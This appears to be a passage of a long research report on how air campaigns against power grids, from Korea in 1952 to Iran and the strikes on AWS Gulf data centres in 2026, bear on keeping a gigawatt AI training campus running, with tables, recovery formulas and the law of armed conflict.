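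A 1 GW AI campus would have taken about 1.5 percent of Iran's peak supply, a much smaller share than in Serbia or Ukraine. The national grid could have powered it through the spring with little trouble. In summer, if the government had treated it like other industry and the restrictions had required a complete shutdown, it would have lost up to two days in seven, or 29 percent of its running time. Most of that loss would have come from the power shortage that predated the bombing, rather than from the bombing itself.

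### Why the grid was hard to black out

Analysts call Iran's grid dispersed because no plant provides much of its power. Their counts of the plants vary, probably because they differ over which small ones to include. Plowright and Alonso give roughly 90, DW counts 98 that run on natural gas, TRT World gives about 130 thermal plants, and Patricia Marins, a military analyst whom Aris interviewed, says 130 to 150. The largest plant can produce 2,868 MW, or 2.9 percent of nameplate capacity, and Marins estimates that the five to ten largest together provide less than 15 to 20 percent. By comparison, North Korea had 13 generating facilities in 1952, and Iraq had 19 large stations in 1991.

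To Marins, Iran appears to have built its grid for a war against a much stronger air force. Oral Toga, a researcher at the Centre for Iranian Studies in Ankara, told TRT World that this is only partly true, because geography spread the plants out and sanctions blocked large integrated projects. But Iran did learn from the Iraqi attacks of the 1980s and the American campaign against Iraq in 1991, and it invested in backup capacity, protection for critical sites and the ability of some regions to run independently of the national grid. Toga says the grid is not war-proof but is unlikely to collapse quickly.

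Iran's remaining weak points are common to most large grids. Toga names the major transformer stations and trunk lines, but he thinks a national blackout would take hundreds of sorties and a sustained campaign. Iran has up to 5,000 large and medium substations, so losing a few would cause only local blackouts. Gas fuels about four-fifths of the country's electricity, so losing gas can reduce output even at undamaged plants. The war cut Iran's gas production by about 95 million cubic metres, which the oil minister expected to restore by the end of September, according to The National's *Iran loses 95 million cubic metres of natural gas output* (2026). Iran's power lines to neighbours such as Turkey and Armenia are too small to replace much lost output.

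Dispersal protects against a sudden national blackout better than against a long shortage. TRT World points out that Iran could make up for losing its largest plant by suspending electricity exports. That was reasonable in March, but in July the same loss would have added about a fifth to a shortfall that was already causing power cuts. Ukraine had a surplus of power stations that cushioned its early losses, but Iran had no such surplus in summer.

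The United States and Israel did not try to destroy Iran's grid, so the strongest claims about it, such as energy analyst Michael Spyker's that it is "nearly impossible to destroy", remain untested. Iran's quick recoveries show how well the grid copes with scattered damage, much of it unintended, but they are weaker evidence of how it would cope with a campaign designed to keep the power off.

Iran also lacks a large nuclear supply like Ukraine's, which Russia was reluctant to bomb. Its one working nuclear power plant has about 1 percent of the country's generating capacity, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency warned against attacking it.

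### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

AWS groups its data centres into regions. Each region has several availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections, so that the region can keep working if one zone fails. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The UAE region lost two of its three zones and the Bahrain region lost one. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

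AWS reported damage to the buildings and to the equipment that delivers power inside them. Fire suppression caused water damage in some places. Cooling systems also had mechanical failures, and blast and fire harmed sensitive equipment that the drones had not struck, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. The Bahrain zone first went down because of what AWS called a localised power issue, so the initial problem there may have been closer to idling than to destruction.

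Several large UAE banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem soon reported disruptions from the outages. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, either by copying data they could still reach or by restoring backups held elsewhere. By September most customers had resumed operations that way. Customers who had spread their systems over several zones in one region were prepared for a breakdown at one site, but the attackers had disabled several.

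Iran struck AWS in Bahrain again a few weeks later, and the last reported strike came in early April. AWS then expected service in the UAE to take several months to return to normal and stopped billing customers there. The shaky truce slowed repairs because it made little sense to install new servers that Iran might hit. A worldwide chip shortage also slowed them by making replacement equipment harder to get.

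On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore resources and data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). It also could not restore data kept only in Bahrain, where the damage covered several zones and exceeded what the services were designed to survive (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and continuing recovery work in the other affected zones. It promised an update "in the coming months" but gave no date for a return to service. The UAE was considering underground data centres (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

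### Hours for the network, months for the buildings

| What the attacks damaged | Recovery |
|---|---|
| About 2,000 points in Iran's power system | Most outages over within an hour, by the official account |
| Iranian power plants, 7,000 MW | 2,500 MW back two months after the ceasefire; 4,500 MW severely damaged |
| AWS in the UAE | Data held only in one zone lost; repairs still under way after six months |
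| AWS in Bahrain | Region offline after six months; data held only there lost |

Grid operators can often route power around broken lines and substations, as they did in Ukraine. A data centre has no such way around a flooded server hall, and its owner has to buy new machines. In this respect the data centres resemble the severely damaged power plants, which were also out for months.

The comparison has limits. Iran hit AWS deliberately and repeatedly, whereas much of the damage to Iran's network was a side effect of attacks on other targets. A government at war will also send crews out under fire to restore electricity, while a company can tell its customers to go elsewhere and put off repairs until the war ends. AWS's slow recovery therefore partly reflects a business decision.

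AWS customers recovered much faster than the buildings did because other regions had room for their work. Other regions would probably not have room for the work of a gigawatt AI campus. Nobody in this war seems to have tried to stop a data centre by attacking the public grid that supplied it. The AWS sites lost power because of damage on or near the sites.

### The law on power plants that serve civilians and soldiers

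Under the law of armed conflict, attackers may aim only at military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Many power stations supply both barracks and hospitals. Lawyers call such objects dual-use, but the law has no category between military and civilian, so a station that meets the definition is a military objective even if most of its customers are civilians.

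Attacking it can still be unlawful, because the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Commanders must also spare any part of a power system that serves only civilians, if they can reasonably separate it from the rest.

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, argued in March that the United States could lawfully strike Iran's power plants. In Lawfire's *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful*, he points out that American bases at home get most of their electricity from the commercial grid and sees no reason to think Iran's forces are different, especially since some had moved into cities. He also relies on the American view, which he acknowledges is controversial, that an object can be a lawful target if it sustains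 a war effort. The Revolutionary Guards control much of Iran's economy, so cutting the country's electricity would also reduce their income.

On proportionality, Dunlap follows the Pentagon's law of war manual, which counts harm that the attack would cause directly or very soon. If patients would die when a hospital lost power, commanders must count those deaths. They need not count remote harm, because it is hard to predict and because the government that controls the population is primarily responsible for protecting it. Dunlap thinks a reasonable commander could find the expected civilian harm acceptable when weighed against the danger that the closed strait posed to ships and to world food and energy supplies.

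Dunlap also argues from reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may commit to make an enemy obey the law. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, bans reprisals against civilians and civilian objects, but the United States, Israel and Iran never joined it, and Washington denies that the ban binds states outside the treaty. Dunlap considers Iran's attacks on neutral ships serious enough to justify a reprisal after a clear warning. Trump's 22 July threat to answer each munition fired at shipping fits this argument better than his broader threats do.

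The first objection to striking Iran's power plants is that it would bring little military advantage. Plowright and Alonso cite Joseph Webster and Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who argue that Iran's armed forces have only limited ties to the national grid and run mainly on diesel and jet fuel. If so, strikes would hurt civilians a great deal and the military very little. Griffith also found that armies use little electricity and get priority for what remains. Dunlap's evidence is about American bases, and he infers that Iran's forces are similar. Trump's threats to destroy "all" the plants are also hard to reconcile with a rule that requires a military reason for each target. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, condemned the threats on 7 April and warned that deliberate attacks on civilian infrastructure were a war crime.

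Critics also object to leaving out remote harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that attackers must consider "reverberating effects", the harms that an attack causes indirectly. This disagreement would decide many cases. Most of the Iraqi deaths that researchers linked to the 1991 campaign came weeks or months later, from dirty water and disease. A commander who had to consider reverberating effects could hardly ignore such deaths when planning another attack on a national grid, but the Pentagon's approach might exclude many of them. International Criminal Court judges considered the civilian harm from Russia's strikes on Ukraine's grid serious enough to issue arrest warrants. Dunlap rejects the comparison with Ukraine because he considers the facts very different.

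The critics have the better evidence on military advantage, at least for a campaign against the whole grid. Dunlap's position is stronger for a particular plant that demonstrably supplies a base or a weapons factory, and whether attacking such a plant brings a military advantage depends on facts that outsiders rarely have.

The same rules apply to data centres. The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the AWS site in Bahrain because it hosted work for the US military, which amounts to calling it a dual-use object. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, a contractor to the US Air Force, said that classified government work stays in facilities in the United States, though the struck sites may have held contractors' data and other non-operational material. If that was all they held, the strikes brought little military advantage, while banks and their customers lost services they relied on.

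## How a gigawatt AI campus is powered and what a blackout does to it

The Gulf data centres that Iran struck were cloud sites, which run other companies' payments, apps and records. A campus that mainly trains AI models draws much more power, often has less backup, and loses different things in a blackout.

### From the grid to the chips

In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, expected the computers at the largest planned campus to draw about 2,263 MW when it is complete in 2028, and those at four others to pass 1,500 MW in 2027 or 2028. Cooling and electrical losses add to these figures. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

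Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need a total of 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of American generating capacity and 2.5 percent of China's, but it is half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's.

A campus this large usually takes its power from the transmission grid, and its own substations lower the voltage in stages to a level the servers can use. Computing sites draw a steady amount of power around the clock, unlike steel mills, whose demand rises and falls with production, according to *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026), a paper from the Texas grid operator, ERCOT.

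Many new campuses will also have their own power plants, mostly gas-fired, because utilities can take years to extend the grid to them. Early in 2026 Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, estimated that about 30 percent of planned American data-centre capacity would have its own generation. Developers announce more than they build, so the share of finished capacity could be quite different.

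A private power plant makes a campus less dependent on the grid, but the plant needs spare turbines and a supply of gas. A campus that needs 1,000 MW and has ten 100 MW turbines loses a tenth of its supply whenever one stops, so it needs an eleventh to meet the N-1 rule. In Texas in 2021, some of the emergency power cuts shut down gas facilities that fuelled power stations, which worsened both the gas and power shortages.

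If the grid fails, batteries take over at once and last for minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start. The generators can run for as long as they have fuel, and commercial data centres commonly store enough for one to three days. Full diesel backup for a gigawatt campus would require more than 300 of the largest standby generators, at about 3 MW each, and 12 million litres of fuel for two days.

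Owners of training sites have less reason to pay for full backup power. A bank cannot take payments while its cloud provider is down, and the provider may owe it compensation, but a stopped training run can resume later. Microsoft has described a design in which a highly reliable grid connection replaces generators and battery systems for the AI chips. The owner of such a site would still want backup for its stored data, its network and some of its cooling. It is unclear how many training campuses use this kind of design, because few owners publish their backup arrangements.

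### When the power fails

The power supply inside a server stores enough energy to run it for about a fiftieth of a second. If the voltage recovers within that time, the server keeps running. Otherwise an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery or flywheel system that switches in almost instantly, has to supply power in the meantime. Engineers call staying connected through a brief disturbance "ride-through".

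NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes three kinds of UPS. A central battery system serves 2 to 5 MW of equipment, and small units of 3 to 4 kW do the same job inside individual racks. Both normally return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. The third kind uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

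If grid power stays off and the site has no generators, the operators use the minutes of battery power to save their work and shut down in an orderly way. Without batteries, the chips stop and lose everything in memory. Sudden power loss rarely damages chips, because they stop producing heat immediately. Losing the pumps and fans while the chips are still running is more dangerous, because liquid-cooled chips can overheat within seconds or minutes. The controls must therefore keep the coolant moving or turn the chips off. In freezing weather, a long outage can also damage water pipes, as it did in Kyiv's apartment blocks.

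Restarting takes much longer than stopping. Crews bring back cooling first, then the network and storage, and then the servers in groups. Some parts that worked before the outage will fail when they come back on, and crews need time to find the failed parts in a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips.

The grid also limits how fast a campus can restart. Operators restoring power after a blackout reconnect customers in small blocks, and a 1 GW campus would be a fifth of the load on a recovering grid that could supply 5 GW. The campus would have to reconnect in many steps, and an operator with other customers waiting might leave it until last. NERC advises grid operators to agree in advance how fast large loads may come back.

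### Northern Virginia, July 2024

A campus can also lose grid power because its own equipment disconnects it. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects lines from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted no more than 66 milliseconds and lowered the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

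The grid's protection worked correctly every time, but about 1,500 MW of demand was lost, all of it from data centres that the utility had not disconnected. In the presentation *Data Center Event*, NERC engineer Bauer (2025) counted about 60 separate data-centre loads, each of which dropped between 2 and 85 MW.

NERC traced most of the loss to a setting that typically moves a data centre to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and keeps it there until staff reconnect it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

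When so much demand disappears, power plants suddenly produce too much electricity, so frequency and voltage rise. Losing a power station has the opposite effect. This time the frequency reached only 60.047 cycles a second and returned to normal in about four minutes, while the voltage rose 7 percent above normal before operators brought it down. Neither was dangerous, but excess voltage started the Iberian blackout of 2025.

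A second loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. A mechanical failure took out another 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia. About 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power, which raised the grid voltage and caused a second group of 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, less than the two groups combined, perhaps because some sites had already reconnected. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

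Attacks on a grid cause many short circuits. A campus with settings like these could therefore spend hours on batteries and diesel even while its grid connection still worked, and one without diesel would stop. The published outage times from Ukraine and Serbia end when the grid could supply customers again, so they would understate how long such a campus stayed off.

### The rules since then

American regulators began with advice. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), issued on 4 May, set out steps to address the risks of large computing sites, including those with power plants beside them. Companies on NERC's register had to answer 33 questions by 3 August but faced no penalty if they did not take the steps, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

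Texas went further on 9 July, when its utility commission approved rules that set the ranges of voltage and frequency within which large computing sites must stay connected. The rules took effect on 1 August. Some older sites are exempt, though ERCOT may ask them to use less power at times. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports an industry representative's estimate that compliance would cost $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $500 million to $1 billion for a gigawatt campus. The industry has an incentive to estimate high. Large power users also dispute ERCOT's authority to impose the rules.

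A week after the Texas vote, and six days before the biggest of the Virginia events, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). NERC's draft passed its final industry ballot in October. It would cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100,000 volts or above (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

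PJM expected this first set of standards to leave out minimum ride-through requirements, which would follow in 2027. PJM (2026) did not wait and asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own voltage and frequency rules, to take effect on 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have a year to comply. About 10 GW of large computing sites already draw on PJM's grid, and PJM forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030.

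### Checkpoints

During training, thousands of chips repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The system periodically saves a checkpoint containing the parameters, the optimiser's running record of recent adjustments, and its place in the training data. After an interruption, it loads the last checkpoint and repeats only the work done since.

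Training systems need checkpoints even when the electricity never fails. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. A gigawatt campus might have 500,000 chips, if each draws 2 kW with its share of the cooling and other equipment. If interruptions rose in proportion, one would occur about every six minutes. The owners must be able to replace a failed machine without restarting everything, and their software has to recover from faults all day.

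How often to save is a trade-off, since each save takes time and each gap risks work. If a save halts training for a time *s*, and interruptions come on average every *M*, the total waste is smallest when the interval between saves is about

√(2 × *s* × *M*).

If saving a checkpoint takes 30 seconds and a failure occurs every three hours, the interval between checkpoints comes to roughly 13 minutes. A failure at a random moment would destroy six or seven minutes of work on average. A blackout of the whole campus can destroy more, because some systems keep their newest checkpoints in the memory of other servers, which would also lose power. The last copy on permanent storage might be an hour old or more.

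The table assumes that the campus has no backup, that its surviving checkpoint is an hour old, and that a restart takes longer after a longer stop. The restart times are illustrative.

| Power is off for | Restart | Work to repeat | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 2 hours | 1 hour | About 3 hours |
| One day | 12 hours | 1 hour | About 37 hours |
| 30 days | 2 days | 1 hour | About 32 days |

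The lost work is the same in each row. A month's outage loses a month of computing time because the chips stand idle, but the campus keeps almost everything it had already computed. A one-minute outage loses 180 times its own length, so even a training site gains a lot from a few minutes of batteries.

Because restarts are slow, rotating power cuts also stop training for much longer than the power is off. In the invented country of the first section, a campus rationed like everyone else had electricity for 12 hours a day. If that came as four periods of three hours, and each restart took two hours, the campus would train for only four hours a day. Advance notice would let it save a checkpoint just before each cut, but it would still have to restart. Getting half its power all day would be far more useful to the campus than getting full power for half the day, so Ukraine's capacity limits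 on industry would suit it better than hourly outages.

### Serving users, and moving the work

Running a finished model for users doesn't require a long unbroken computation. The owner loads copies of the model onto many groups of chips, and each group answers separate requests. If one site fails, the requests under way are lost, but new ones can go to another site within seconds if it has room. Users won't wait ten days for an answer, so a company that can't serve them elsewhere loses that business for good. That risk is the main reason cloud sites carry more backup power.

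Suppose a model has two trillion parameters and its training checkpoint takes ten bytes for each, or 20 trillion bytes in all. A connection carrying 100 billion bits a second would send the checkpoint to another city in under half an hour. Finding enough chips there to continue the training run would be harder. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the site that held the record 14 months ago has only about a quarter of the capacity of today's leader.

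Moving a run to such a site for good would often delay it more than waiting for the power to return. A run with 60 days left would need 240 days at a quarter of the speed. In a short outage, it is better to continue the run there only until the power returns. Ten days at that speed saves two and a half days of work, less the time for two moves, and the other site has to put its own work aside.

Some training is easier to spread across sites. Google has trained models across several data centres at once since at least 2023, using very fast links, and a run arranged that way can lose a site and continue more slowly. In reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores, much of the computing goes into generating the answers, which can be done almost anywhere. A second campus helps most if it is on a different grid, because one fault can disconnect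 many neighbouring sites at once, as a faulty line did to dozens of data-centre loads in Virginia.

### Ten days without the grid

If the grid fails for ten days during a 100-day training run, a 1 GW campus without on-site generation sits idle for all ten. If the restart takes another day, including the hour or so of repeated work, the run finishes on day 111.

Now suppose that an on-site gas plant normally covers half of the load and keeps running. At half speed, the campus does five days' work in the ten days. Rearranging the run for fewer chips, and back again afterwards, might take half a day, so the run finishes halfway through day 106. It could finish slightly earlier, because when a chip runs below full power, its speed falls by a smaller percentage than its power.

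| Supply during the ten days | Work done | Restart or rearrangement | Delay to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 day | 11 days |
| Half the load, for all ten days | 5 days' worth | Half a day | 5.5 days |
| Half the load, for two days until the diesel runs out | 1 day's worth | 1 day | 10 days |

If an outage lasts *T* days, on-site plants cover a share *c* of the load, and restarting takes *R* days, the delay is about *T* × (1 − *c*) + *R*. Five two-day outages have the same total length as one ten-day outage, but the campus would have to restart five times. With no on-site generation and a one-day restart each time, the delay would be 15 days instead of 11.

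To cover half the load, the gas plant also has to keep running when the grid fails. At that moment it can supply 500 MW while the campus demands 1,000 MW, so its generators will slow down and disconnect unless the campus sheds half its load almost at once. If the controls fail to do that, the whole site goes dark and the plant needs a black start, meaning a restart without outside power.

On-site diesel generators covering half the load, or 500 MW, for ten days would burn 30 million litres of fuel, so only a plant supplied by pipeline is practical for an outage that long. The owner would also have to choose what to keep running. If it gave the 500 MW to its customers, the training run would stop.

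### Waiting for transformers and turbines

An outage could plausibly last ten days if crews can repair or bypass the damage. If a large transformer or turbine is beyond repair, recovery depends on how quickly manufacturers can deliver a replacement. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in 2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks (almost two and a half years) for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power stations to the grid.

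Buyers wait longest for the biggest gas turbines. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 GW of turbines, and planned to make about 20 GW a year from the middle of 2026. At that rate, a new buyer would wait about four years. Smaller turbines and gas engines arrive sooner, so many data-centre developers buy them.

These are waiting times for ordinary customers in peacetime. A determined government could move a campus to the front of a manufacturer's queue or, like Iraq and Ukraine, take equipment from elsewhere. A country building tens of gigawatts of data centres has transformers and generators on order and in delivery, and could divert some from unfinished sites to a damaged one. That would speed up the repair of one campus but delay others. It would help much less if the attacker damaged many substations at once, since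 each would need spares of the right voltage and size.

### Who loses power first

Ukraine limits its large industrial users before it cuts off households, and American rules for new data centres are moving in the same direction. The main provision of Texas's Senate Bill 6 of 2025, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026), requires utilities to be able to curtail large loads during emergency cuts ordered by the grid operator if those loads connect after 31 December 2025. According to Utility Dive, the rule covers loads of 75 MW or more, which must install shutoff equipment before they connect. Supporters hoped to avoid a repeat of the February 2021 freeze, when millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running.

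The Texas law also lets the grid operator order large customers with backup for at least half of their demand to either run it or cut their consumption, but only after the operator has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market. A campus with enough diesel generators would then keep working until its fuel ran out, while one with too little backup to fall under this provision would stop only later, during emergency cuts.

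Federal officials have used emergency orders to similar effect. On 26 January 2026 the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) allowed PJM to direct data centres and other large customers to use their backup generators as a last resort until the end of the month. The department issued another such order for 18 to 20 May. PJM had requested it because of an unexpected heat wave, according to E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*. Both orders lasted days and moved data centres onto their own power without switching them off.

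In the central United States, the grid operator SPP instead lets data centres connect sooner, for up to seven years, if they accept that it will curtail their power in grid emergencies. Energy Central reported these terms in June 2026, after FERC approved the scheme.

Turning off a gigawatt campus would free enough power for about 200,000 Texas homes at peak demand, by a rule of thumb that ERCOT used in 2021. In a severe shortage, officials who answer to voters would therefore have an obvious reason to disconnect data centres first.

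But legislators and regulators wrote the rules with freezes and heat waves in mind, and a government can change them quickly. The Texas provision already exempts certain loads. Section 202(c), the basis for the orders that sent data centres to their generators, also applies in wartime, and it lets the energy secretary direct where electricity goes. The secretary could use the same authority that took data centres off the grid for three days in May to keep one supplied while the cities around it lost power.

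## What the campaigns imply for idling an AI campus

In the air campaigns since 1950, the share of a country's power that attackers cut off was a poor predictor of how long the power stayed off. NATO's graphite filaments and its explosives each cut off roughly 70 percent of Serbia's supply in May 1999. Most of the country had electricity again within a day of the first filament attack, but the explosives caused a shortage that lasted into the winter.

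| Campaign | Power lost | First supply back | Full capacity back | Who came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, June 1952 | About 90% | Two to four weeks | Two months at the largest plant, then bombed again | Industry, then waterworks |
| North Vietnam, 1967 and 1972 | 85%, then almost 90% | Priority users switched to generators | Six months for one Hanoi station | Government, key factories, embassies |
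| Iraq, 1991 | 88–97% | About six weeks, when the bombing stopped | About 16 months after the ceasefire in Baghdad | Security services, later Baghdad |
| Serbia, early May 1999 (filaments) | About 70% | By midday in half of Belgrade | 15–16 hours, later about 4 | No clear order |
| Serbia, late May 1999 (explosives) | 70–80% | 30% of Belgrade after two and a half days | About 85% of earlier output after eight months | Central Belgrade, the Bor copper mine |
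| Ukraine, winter 2025–26 | About 9 of 17.6 GW | Hours to days | 4 GW back by April, cuts again in October | Critical users, then households, then heavy industry |
| Iran, spring 2026 | 7% | Under an hour in most cases, officially | 2.5 of 7 GW after two months | No clear order |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Most are shares of generating capacity, but NATO never specified what its 70 percent for Serbia measured. The Ukrainian figure adds up damage over a whole season, while crews were making repairs.

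Recovery time depended mainly on what the attackers damaged. Crews needed hours to clear filaments off intact equipment. Repairing broken lines and substations took hours in Iran and about three weeks in Ukraine in February 2026. Restoring wrecked power stations took months or years, although crews often did better than forecast. Musings on Iraq's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016), a post on a history blog, cites a Harvard estimate that the war damaged 17 of Iraq's 20 generating plants, 11 of them total losses. Yet six months after the ceasefire, the country could meet two-thirds of its old peak demand.

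A lasting shortage nearly always took repeated attacks. American bombers had to return to North Korea's largest plant 11 weeks after the first raid, and Russia has run a new campaign against Ukraine's grid every year. Iraq comes closest to an exception, since it was short of power for more than a year after the bombing ended. But aircraft had attacked its stations for 43 days, one of them 13 times, and sanctions then kept out spare parts.

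### How much of the time a campus would be dark

A simple model shows how repair and repetition work together. Suppose an attack cuts off a campus and crews need *R* days to restore its supply. The next successful attack comes *T* days after that. Each cycle lasts *R* + *T* days, and the grid is down for *R* of them. If on-site generation covers a share *c* of the load, then

share of computing time lost = *R* / (*R* + *T*) × (1 − *c*).

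| Case | *R* | *T* | Lost with no on-site power | Lost with half the load on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia, 2 to 7 May 1999 | 15 hours | 4.4 days | 12.5% | 6% |
| Serbia, 7 to 22 May 1999 | 4 hours | 14 days | 1% | 0.6% |
| North Korea's largest plant, June to September 1952 | 61 days | 21 days | 74% | 37% |
| Kyiv, January 2026 | 12 hours | 7.25 days | 6% | 3% |

The Korean row assumes a factory that needed the plant's whole output. A factory that was first in line for power would have done better, because some power returned after about four weeks. With *R* at 27 days and the second raid on the same date, it would have lost 33 percent of its time instead of 74 percent. A training run that needed 100 days of work would have taken 150 days at the lower loss rate and 390 days at the higher one.

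The formula assumes that supply is either on or off, that every attack succeeds completely, and that the on-site plant keeps running when the grid fails. It also omits the time a campus needs to restart. Adding 12 hours of restart time would raise the loss in the first Serbian row from 12.5 to 22.5 percent.

The Kyiv row shows where the formula fails. Using OSW's upper estimate of half a day to repair most drone damage and the four massive attacks of that January, the formula gives a loss of 6 percent. Yet on 7 February the city had electricity for only one and a half to two hours a day, so it was without power more than 90 percent of the time. Each attack had added to damage that crews had not finished repairing, and Kyiv was also sharing a national shortage in very cold weather. Once damage outpaces repair, the rationing arithmetic for a country short of power is a better guide than *R*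 and *T*.

Where the formula does hold, the number of attacks needed depends heavily on how long repairs take. To keep a campus dark half the time, an attacker has to strike again after each recovery within the time the repair took. That means about 1,100 successful attacks a year if repairs take four hours, and three if they take two months. An attacker who wants a long stoppage therefore has a strong reason to wreck power stations, which also does the most lasting harm to everyone else.

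Repeated strikes have become cheaper since 1999. The Modern War Institute puts the cost of a Russian attack drone at about $20,000 and that of a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million, and concludes that precision weapons have permanently shifted the balance towards the attacker. Ukraine's experience supports the point about cost better than the conclusion, because Russia launched thousands of drones and missiles without paralysing the grid. Russia was also attacking a neighbour, whereas China and the United States would have to reach each other across an ocean.

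### What carries over to a gigawatt campus

The next table applies each campaign to a 1 GW campus that bought all its power from the grid.

| Campaign | Probable effect on the campus | Does it suggest that idling is easy? |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, North Vietnam | No supply, whatever its priority | Yes, for very small grids |
| Iraq | Dark for about three months, even with top priority | Yes, at the price of a war and a national blackout |
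| Serbia, filaments | Hours dark per attack, plus the restart | No |
| Serbia, explosives | Dark for days or weeks, then running only if others went without | Partly |
| Ukraine | Ran most of the time if the government favoured it, with long cuts if not | Only if the government gave it low priority |
| Iran | Little lost in spring, up to two days in seven in summer | No, since most of the summer shortage predated the war |

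The best argument for idling a campus is the size of its load, which is far more than emergency generators can carry for long. The operator also cannot move the campus or hide its demand by spreading it across many workshops, as North Korea did with its arms production.

Owners can respond by building their own power plants, but that takes time. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* examines the equipment American AI data centres will need by 2030 and warns that supply-chain problems could slow both grid expansion and the private plants companies build to avoid waiting for it.

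Although an AI campus is a large load, one with intact chips and checkpoints could resume work within a couple of days. The Kryvyi Rih steelworks and Amazon's Gulf data centres, by contrast, were still out of action months after direct hits.

The campaigns don't settle whether authorities would give a campus priority for power, because governments made different choices. North Korea reconnected industry before the waterworks, and Iraq's interrogators had light when surgeons did not. Serbia restricted industry to protect households, and Ukraine cuts off its steelmakers first. The choices probably differed because the factories served different purposes. North Korean industry was making things for the war, while Ukraine's steelworks were mostly commercial businesses. A government that saw its AI project as a matter of survival would be more likely to give the campus priority, as North Korea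 did with its industry.

Such a government could also cut many other uses of electricity first. In Japan during the Second World War, Griffith writes, the ministry in charge banned illuminated signs and the use of lifts in buildings under five floors, imposed "electric holidays" on some industries, and gave lower-priority users monthly quotas with a heavy surcharge for going over.

A large country has more generating capacity to draw on than any of the countries in the table. Griffith wrote in the early 1990s that most American power stations ran at about 60 percent of capacity and could efficiently run at 75. American plants could produce roughly 1,200 GW if all of them ran at once, and Epoch AI expects all the country's AI data centres to need at most 30 GW by late 2027. Even a loss on the Korean scale, 90 percent, would leave about 120 GW, four times what those data centres need, if the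 surviving plants could deliver power to them and the government was willing to impose drastic cuts on everybody else. It is doubtful that the government would be, but attackers have never come close to knocking out 90 percent of a grid that size. Ukraine had 38 GW of available capacity before the invasion, and Iran's 99 GW grid went through only scattered strikes.

Repair would probably also be faster than in the historical cases. Crews in Iraq and Serbia worked under sanctions, and those in Ukraine work under fire. After a single limited strike on a country otherwise at peace, the ports, factories and contractors would still be working. But the crews would be inexperienced. Serbian engineers restored power much faster after some practice, so a country that had never been bombed would be slow at first. It might also have to wait for large transformers.

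Griffith blames American planners for two recurring mistakes. They knew how much power an enemy produced but very little about what losing it would do, and they assumed that the enemy would not react. He quotes Carl Kaysen, a wartime intelligence analyst, who wrote that many substitutes are "not discovered or known until necessity forces their discovery". An estimate of how long a campus would stay idle could easily go wrong in the same way, because the *R* in the formula depends on what workarounds the other side finds.

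Moving the work elsewhere is the defence with the least support. Most of Amazon's Gulf customers moved their systems to other regions, but those systems were small compared with a large training run. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that backup computing capacity is necessary to work through a disruption, and that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. It recommends at least $500 billion in additional computing capacity by 2030 and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences. A government could still free up capacity in an emergency by taking chips from other users, which is easier than building spare capacity in advance.

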